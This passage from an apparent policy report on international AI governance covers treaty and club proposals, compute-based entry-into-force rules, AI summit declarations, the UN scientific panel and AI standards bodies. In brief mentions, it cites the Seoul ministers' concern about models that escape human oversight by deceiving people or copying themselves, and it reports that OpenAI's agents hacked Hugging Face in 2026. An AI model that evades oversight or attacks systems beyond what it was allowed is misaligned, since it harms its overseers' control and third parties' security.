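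If a country that cheated had more than a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe, cheating would not be in its interest even without inspectors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses roughly this reasoning to argue that self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But a government that puts the risk at 2% values cheating at 147, so inspectors would have to catch it cheating about 61% of the time to deter it. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much inspection is enough, and the government most sceptical of the danger will need the most inspection.

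All of these models depend on what their builders assume governments want. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a more detailed game in which states propose restraint, join it, comply and later restart development, but its values for each country's interests and monitoring costs are illustrative. Such work is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but not for predicting whether Beijing would sign.

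### Proposals for an AI club

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies or models. Its inspectors would check whether a government sets and enforces minimum standards for the developers under its authority. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. Aviation has a somewhat similar system. If the American regulator finds that another country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines cannot add flights to the United States.

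Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that tests cannot yet give confident assurance that a particular system is safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Certifying countries avoids this problem, because an inspector can still find out whether a government requires tests and acts on bad results. The import ban is the weak point. As more companies use AI for design, writing and scheduling, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would cover nearly everything, and customs officers could not tell which goods violated it. Members would also have to be willing to use the ban against a very large economy. They could probably defend it in the WTO only under the exceptions for protecting life or national security.

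Chips are easier to withhold, because few companies make the best ones. A club could sell them freely to any state that adopted its safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections get access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States came close to a chip version in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Companies in most of the world could have bought large numbers of advanced chips only if their data centres met American conditions. Those conditions mainly concerned theft and smuggling, and had little to do with model safety. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before most companies had to comply.

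The threat of withholding chips gets weaker with time. A state that already has its chips loses only future deliveries if it breaks the rules, and a state that learns to make good chips at home loses very little. Withholding chips also costs the members' own companies sales, so those companies will lobby for exceptions.

Other proposals would reserve the most dangerous work for members. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Miotti and Wasil for a multinational consortium that alone could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would get a share in the strongest legal models, which is a better reason to join than rules alone. Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty of their own, with audits and the power to order a pause. It would reduce risk most if it covered the two leading states. A club that included only one of them would have the same problem as the four-state club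 that left out a big developer.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training runs and ban some research, while people kept access to existing AI applications. This proposal best matches where the risk lies, but it also requires the most from the two governments least inclined to agree. In the ten-state model, it corresponds to a high level of effort, which can be sustained only with a heavy penalty.

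### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a club with a different membership, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another with AI, speed up the spread of its benefits, and refuse to use it for repression. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Like Nordhaus's proposal, this one aims to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so, but it uses access to chips instead of tariffs.

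Unlike most AI proposals, the coalition would offer a benefit valuable enough to make states want to join. It would also start with governments that already trust one another with secrets, and could bring companies in a dozen countries under compatible tests. Amodei's company has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, but that does not make the argument wrong.

The obvious objection to a club of willing states is that it leaves out China. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan extends the objection to other excluded states. He points out that a biological weapon designed with an AI model would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors have to be where the danger is, and a closed group has no right to send them to its rivals. States are also unlikely to obey rules they had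 no part in writing. Ryan notes that the nuclear powers built alliances too, but they designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends.

Ryan concedes that inspection can fail for political reasons even in a universal treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of work. The nuclear precedent is also not fully universal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and a few others never joined. Still, the objection about inspection is hard to answer. If the coalition suspected a secret training run in China, it could use spies and satellites but would have no right to inspect the data centre.

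A second problem is the penalty. Nordhaus's tariff works because a country can escape it by adopting the carbon price. Amodei's coalition would deny chips to states that reject its political values as well as its safety rules, and the present Chinese government could not meet those terms without becoming a different kind of government. The chip ban would therefore remain in place however careful China's laboratories were. It would give Beijing no reason to adopt the safety rules, and Beijing might take more risks to catch up.

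Chip controls can still make the world safer by slowing a careless outsider, whatever they do to its incentives. In the five-state example, they would keep the outsider's risk near 5% when work might otherwise have moved there. But this works only while the outsider is well behind, and the best Chinese models are within months of the American ones. To change Chinese behaviour as well, the members would have to offer to loosen the controls in return for tests and inspections. They could make that offer without admitting China.

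According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei supports a pause only if it is part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to agree. These positions are compatible with the coalition of democracies because a rule on testing delays a product by weeks and is worth having even if some competitors ignore it, while a company that pauses alone can lose its lead.

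### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have formed several groups on AI, but none is a safety club. The most formal is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 members drafted it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. China took no part. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened, more than a dozen governments had signed it but none had ratified it.

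Parties to the convention must assess how AI systems affect people's rights, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. These duties apply mainly to public authorities, and each government chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention sets no compute threshold and does not require testing of frontier models. It might stop an agency from using a biased system to decide who gets benefits, but it would do very little about a laboratory that lost control of a model.

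It also gives its members no benefits they can withhold from outsiders. By Nordhaus's reasoning, it should attract mostly governments that already do what it requires. Its use is probably to keep later governments from backing out.

### Pax Silica and the November accord

The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and ports. On 15 November 2026 its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the same agreement, though it sounds like a separate one because the article repeats the Financial Times' count of nine governments. *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026) lists the nine as the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel,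 Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department also lists Singapore, according to *Ahead of QUAD* (The Hitavada, 2026), as does *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

The signatories agreed to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and to protect them together from theft, illegal transfer and hostile buyers. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and technology security. The declaration covers "AI security" in the sense of keeping AI technology out of the wrong hands. It includes no promise to test models, report accidents or limit development. Protecting technology from theft overlaps with safety when the technology is a dangerous model, but the declaration is mostly about hardware and factories.

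The text does not name China, but everyone seems to understand that it concerns China. The signing came four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

The group of ten still lacks Taiwan and the Netherlands, both vital to the chip supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, expected the Netherlands to sign the following week with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to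 Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

India signed Pax Silica after long resisting plurilateral agreements in Geneva. Its stated objection was to small groups using the WTO, so joining one outside the WTO is consistent with that position. It can also gain a good deal from the agreement, including investment and a place in the chip supply chain.

Unlike the Council of Europe convention, Pax Silica controls things that outsiders want, but it lacks the convention's legal duties. In principle, its governments could add a safety condition to the benefits they share. But Washington leads the group and has shown little interest in binding safety rules, and partners such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined to obtain chips and investment. They would probably accept a condition on chip security more readily than one on testing models.

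### Counting compute before a treaty takes effect

A safety club could copy the Information Technology Agreement, whose tariff cuts began only once participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products it covered. States would sign a treaty whose obligations would not take effect until those that had ratified it held a set share of the world's frontier computing power. No government would then have to restrain its companies before its main rivals did the same.

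Environmental treaties have used such rules with mixed results. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed eleven ratifications from states that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered, and it took effect on schedule. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 states, including developed countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. A share rule can therefore let one state hold up a treaty, as a consensus rule does. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the WTO.

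The right share for AI depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Those clusters were a small part of the world total, but if the proportions hold worldwide, other states have the remaining 10%.

- With a threshold of 75% or less, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone.
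- Between 75% and 85%, it could do so with other states and without China.
- Above 85% and up to 90%, both would have to ratify, and the two of them would be enough.
- Above 90%, some other states would have to ratify too, and together they could hold out for a price.

So the useful range is only five percentage points wide, and it shifts as the countries' shares change. If the American share rose to 80% and China's fell to 8%, an 88% threshold would let the treaty start without China. American chip controls are meant to push the shares in that direction. Drafters could instead name the two states, which is simpler but gives each an explicit veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of naming states. It needs ratification by 44 named states and has not taken effect since it opened for signature in 1996.

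The drafters would also have to decide whether chips count toward the state where they are located or the state where their owner is based. If an American company runs thousands of chips in the United Arab Emirates, Emirati inspectors can enter the building, while the United States can punish the company. Counting by location seems better for inspection, but it would reward states for hosting data centres, because a larger share of compute gives a state more influence over when the treaty starts.

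The Kyoto Protocol could use 1990 as its base year because emissions change slowly. The stock of AI chips grows so fast that each country's share at signing would be badly out of date before most parliaments had voted, so an AI treaty would need a new count at each ratification. Governments would have to declare their chips, and somebody would have to check the declarations against chipmakers' sales records. Chips that run a chatbot can often also train a model, so the count would have to include most advanced chips, whatever their owners say they use them for.

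Even when measured accurately, a state's share of compute is only a rough guide to its share of the danger, since a state with 2% of the world's compute could host a careless laboratory. The treaty would therefore need a rule for changes after it takes effect. Members could agree that their duties lapse if compute outside the treaty grows past, say, a fifth of the world total. This would protect them if work moved to an outsider, as in the five-state example, but it would also tempt a member that regretted signing to overstate how much compute outsiders had.

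## What AI summits and the UN dialogue have agreed

A safety club would need governments to make commitments about dangerous models, and they have had regular chances to do so at AI summits since 2023. The declarations they signed there are not binding. In a little over two years, the number of signatories has tripled and the passages on severe risk have disappeared.

### Signing or staying out

The WTO adopts a decision if no member objects, and the decision then applies to all 166. An AI summit declaration covers only the governments that choose to sign it, and it places no legal duties on them. The host country drafts the text, negotiates it with other governments before the summit, and publishes it with a list of the governments that signed. A government that dislikes the text can refuse to sign but can't stop others from signing.

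Governments settle much of a summit declaration's wording before their leaders arrive. EU members approved the declaration for the February 2025 Paris summit four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies the declaration as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

When the United States refused to sign in Paris, 58 other countries signed anyway. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit a year later, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and about thirty of them did not sign. Under the WTO's consensus rule, any one of those thirty could have blocked the declaration.

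Large states have some of the power of a veto even without a formal one. A declaration creates no duties, so much of its value depends on who signs it, and any host wants the American and Chinese signatures more than most others. Either government can offer to sign in return for weaker wording. The host can refuse, but the declaration will then lack one of the two countries that build most AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

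Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were most worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and models that do not do what people want. They promised to study these risks together, build national policies around them and support an international research network.

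The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer one the next day. China signed neither. The longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most specific of the series. Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

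The Paris text of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, although CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, and said they would keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", roughly the problem of false and misleading content. Their firmer commitments were on other matters, such as a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study its effect on jobs.

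The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson quoted by CSIS complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. Britain also wanted more on national security.

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, and this time both Washington and London signed the declaration. Published counts of the signatories range from 81, in a Pioneer headline, to 91. When India released the text on 21 February, 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and India announced the final total of 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*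 (2026). That total is made up of 89 countries and two organisations. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March.

AI summits and the UN dialogue have agreed to very little. Under each of seven headings, the signatories of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration recognise or "take note of" a voluntary scheme, such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, or a shared store of testing tools. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety".

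| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Uses of "risk" or "risks" | Most specific promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | 18 | Study frontier risks together and base national policies on them |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | 22 | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries and two organisations | No | Yes | 1 | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
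| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | 0 | None; signatories recognise the importance of secure AI |

Counting words is crude, but anyone who reads the four texts in order will probably reach the same view. The most specific text has the fewest signatories, and China is not among them. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth and specificity, because there are only four summits and the host changed each time.

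### Why the text got thinner

The agenda widened at each summit after Bletchley, which was about frontier safety. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, Paris had six priorities and New Delhi had seven. The Doha Round also had a wide agenda, but WTO members bundled subjects to trade concessions, which governments did not do at the summits. The new subjects took the place of safety in the short declarations, and the wide agenda made each declaration easier to finish because every government could find something in it to like.

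American policy changed sharply in the same period. Joe Biden's administration signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. In New Delhi his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that, because the New Delhi text is so voluntary, the American signature on it may mean Washington is open to soft cooperation.

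But American policy cannot explain the shift away from safety. In May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, the Seoul ministers were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France had by then dropped "safety" from the title. The Paris text also had little substance, even though the United States did not sign it.

Wider participation better explains the change of subject. Most of the roughly sixty governments that signed in New Delhi but not at Bletchley have no frontier developers. Testing rules would apply to other countries' companies, while cheaper computing power, training and models in local languages would help their own people. Brookings describes a shift from safety to spreading the technology. The hosts encouraged it, since France wanted investment and India wanted to show what AI could do for poorer countries. About 300,000 people came to New Delhi, and Brookings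 considered the event more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The newcomers still weren't solely responsible, because they had no veto. All 28 countries that signed at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye also signed in New Delhi. Those 26 could have issued a second, stronger text of their own, as a smaller group had done in Seoul, but they didn't. Some had become more worried about falling behind in AI than about its dangers, and few would have wanted to quarrel with the United States over a non-binding statement.

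The wider audience and the hosts' own interests probably moved the summits away from frontier risk, and American policy then made it hard to return. A text on frontier risk without the United States would leave out the companies that build most frontier models. The trade comparison can explain only part of this outcome, because the summits had no consensus rule and still produced a text that places no obligations on its signatories.

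Brookings notes that safety still had a place on the margins of the New Delhi summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley meeting. The government institutes that test models also still have a network.

### What the companies promised

The firmest promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and publish before the Paris summit its plan for staying below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

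In the Seoul leaders' text, published by the UK government, governments only "note" these commitments. They noted them again in Paris, when the plans were due, but did not list who had produced one.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted published frontier safety policies from twelve of the twenty signatories. It is harder to tell whether a company follows its policy. In August 2025, about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first safety details about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The pledge sets no deadline for publishing test results after a release, so both positions were defensible.

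A company that keeps the pledge perfectly may still be unsafe, because it chooses its own thresholds and can change them. But the pledge gave critics a standard to hold Google to, which none of the governments' declarations did.

In New Delhi, the companies shifted their focus as the governments had. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the first, companies agreed to help produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity. In the second, they promised better tests of how models perform in different languages and settings. Both would be useful, but neither requires a company to hold back a dangerous model.

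### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has a wider membership than any summit, and its General Assembly can decide by majority. In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that applies only to non-military AI.

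The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they write one summary of existing research and present it at the Dialogue. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how likely a danger seems but not which rule to adopt.

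The Assembly adopted the resolution creating both bodies without a vote. The United States could have requested one. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The United States objected six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated.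 The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

At the WTO, the United States stopped the Appellate Body by withholding its consent to new judges. It could not block the UN panel this way, because the Assembly could approve the panel by majority vote. The panel could go ahead despite American opposition because it requires nothing of the United States. If the Assembly voted to make American companies test their models, Washington would ignore the vote, which is the problem with majority rule that Maggi and Morelli described. American opposition may still affect the panel's work, since American companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models.

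The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Other accounts range from 2,200 to 4,200 participants. One of the two co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that wrote the UN Charter in 1945 (ITU, 2026).

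The dialogue produced only the co-chairs' summary of what people said, not a text negotiated by governments. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, training and infrastructure, human rights, and the protection of children. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted rules grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars found very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. They think access to the technology, together with the means to govern it, is the one theme that could produce commitments.

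That could be the start of a bargain. Countries without frontier developers want access, and the countries that have them could grant it in return for support on testing and incident reports. Linking these subjects carries the same danger as it did in the Doha Round, but no single government could veto the deal in the General Assembly.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will have a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year, so governments will have two chances to put severe risk back on the agenda.

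### Military AI and the Manchester Compact

Military AI has its own summits, and support for their agreements has fallen. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to use the technology responsibly. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present, not including the United States or China, signed a list of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command.

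Hosts of the military summits kept to one subject and lost signatures as they made the texts more detailed, while hosts of the civilian summits gained signatures by dropping detail. Neither series has produced a specific text that both the United States and China would sign, and the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have done no better under a consensus rule.

Britain wants to try again through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would go further than anything in the summit declarations since Seoul. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could block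 the compact. Britain could avoid a veto by opening it for signature, but would then have to choose, as every summit host has, between a strong text and many signatories. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries for independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

### Do binding rules need a crisis?

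In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and two colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, doubt that better summits will help. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspectors who look inside its models, and middle powers want access to AI more than rules. Regulators also have far less money and expertise than the companies.

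In their account, a crisis changes this by concentrating harm and attention. Leaders have to decide quickly, authority passes for a while to a few officials or experts, and governments that would normally block a rule find that hard to defend. The opening closes again as attention moves on. They offer four main precedents:

- The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.
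- The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and to Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold.
- WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017, led governments to strengthen their national cybersecurity agencies and helped clarify what states should not do online.
- The COVID-19 pandemic is their warning, because governments responded separately and often badly.

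Only Chernobyl quickly produced a binding treaty. Basel III is an agreement among regulators that each country has to write into its own law, and WannaCry produced no treaty. After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its hardest part, sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. By then the United States had announced it was leaving the WHO.

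The precedents better support another of the researchers' claims, that a crisis helps most where institutions already exist. After Chernobyl, diplomats needed only five months to reach an agreement, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on reporting accidents. The Financial Stability Board replaced an older forum, and the committee behind Basel III dates from the 1970s.

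Governments have also agreed on binding rules without a nuclear accident or germ attack forcing them to, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Fear of such a disaster may have been enough, and in the nuclear case the Cuban missile crisis had made that fear vivid.

The theory had a small test a few months after the Chatham House paper came out. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by late September the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. That was fast by diplomatic standards, which supports the theory. But the channel has no public definition of an incident and doesn't bind either country, so either the shock was too small or nobody had a better text ready.

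Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare rather than wait, by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up back-channels between rivals. They concede that crises have not reliably produced good rules.

There is a strong case against waiting for a crisis to prompt rules, because a crisis is useful only if people can recover from it. Suppose that one in ten AI crises serious enough to move governments is also too serious to recover from, and that half of the others lead to good rules. Waiting then gives a 45% chance of good rules and a 10% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but a government that thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere near 10% should be willing to give up a lot to agree on rules beforehand.

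A crisis could also push governments apart. After Chernobyl everyone knew whose reactor had exploded, but if an AI system crashed a stock exchange or shut down a power grid, the company that built it might hold most of the evidence, and its government might suspect an attack by a rival. Leaders who suspect an attack tend to spend more on their own systems and tell the other side less. The most useful preparation may therefore be a way to establish quickly what happened. Neither the summits nor the UN Dialogue has set one up yet.

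## How standards bodies and AI safety institutes agree on technical rules

A promise to test dangerous models means little until someone specifies which tests to run, how to run them and what counts as a failure. Governments usually leave these details to technical bodies. Standards committees can publish voluntary rules for companies, and AI safety institutes can compare their testing methods, without every country's agreement.

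### From proposal to final ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share one rulebook. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. China's member is a government agency, while ISO's American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit. Participating members of each committee have to vote on drafts, and observing members mostly follow the work. The table gives the main steps in the current rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026).

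| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible group suggests a subject | Two thirds of the participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) |
| Working draft | The experts write a first text | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, over as many drafts as it takes | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
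| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | They vote again over six weeks, with no more technical changes | The same |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can skip the final vote. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within three years, though they can extend the deadline once by up to a year. Under the same rule, the Doha Round of trade talks would have been cancelled by the end of 2005.

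One formal objection prevents consensus at the WTO, but ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", which need not mean unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus. When somebody objects, they check whether an important part of those interests has maintained the objection through minuted meetings. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can proceed even if they fail, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal. A chair who is unsure whether there is consensus can call a vote, which needs a two-thirds majority.

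In the enquiry and final votes, a country's no vote counts only if it gives technical reasons. This requires more than the Sutherland panel wanted from a WTO member blocking a widely supported measure.

Suppose a committee has 40 participating members, and all of them vote. If no other country votes, 11 noes would defeat a draft. If 20 other countries vote yes, it would take 14 noes, because 14 is less than a quarter of all votes cast, so the draft fails only if support among participating members drops below two thirds. If each of the 40 members is independently 90% likely to accept a text, and no other country votes, the draft will pass more than 99% of the time. If any one member could block it, it would pass about 1.5% of the time.

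Microsoft's attempt to make its Office file format an international standard first missed both thresholds and then met them. In September 2007 only 53% of the participating members' votes were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against. After revisions, the draft passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against. Ten countries still voted no, and Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. At the WTO, one formal objection would have blocked the standard. Commercial interests were involved in the voting, though. Microsoft's business partners had joined some national committees shortly beforehand, and the Swedish body threw out its own vote because one member had voted twice.

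### SC 42, where Washington and Beijing both vote

ISO and IEC set up their committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and its chair is an American, Wael Diab, who worked for the Chinese company Huawei when the committee began. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

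In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards, by ISO's count. By mid-2026, ISO had linked 59 of the committee's standards to the UN's development goals. The United States, China, India and Russia were all listed as participating members for the parent committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1). Organisations such as the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the WTO have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them see documents and contribute but not vote.

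Among the main ISO/IEC standards on AI, 22989 (2022) defines terms, 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing risk, and 42005 (2025) covers assessments of how a system affects people. The best known, 42001 (December 2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation has to write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

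A certificate of this kind shows that a company has a process, not that any particular model is safe. None of SC 42's main standards sets a level of ability at which a company should hold a model back. That helps explain why countries that agree on little else could adopt the standards, since a Chinese and an American company can both keep good records without either giving anything up.

### JTC 21 and Europe's missing standards

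The European Union gives AI standards a much larger role. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but states many of them in general terms. For example, a company has to manage risks and provide human oversight, but the Act doesn't specify in detail how. Harmonised standards supply the detail. The European Commission requests them, European standards bodies write them, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one it approves. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the authorities have to prove otherwise.

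The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing these texts since 2021 through a joint committee, JTC 21. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extension to August 2025.

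Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, which works on AI standards, blamed the subject's complexity, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. He also pointed to the size of the committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in its May 2025 meeting in Norway, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025), and over 1,000 more worked through national committees.

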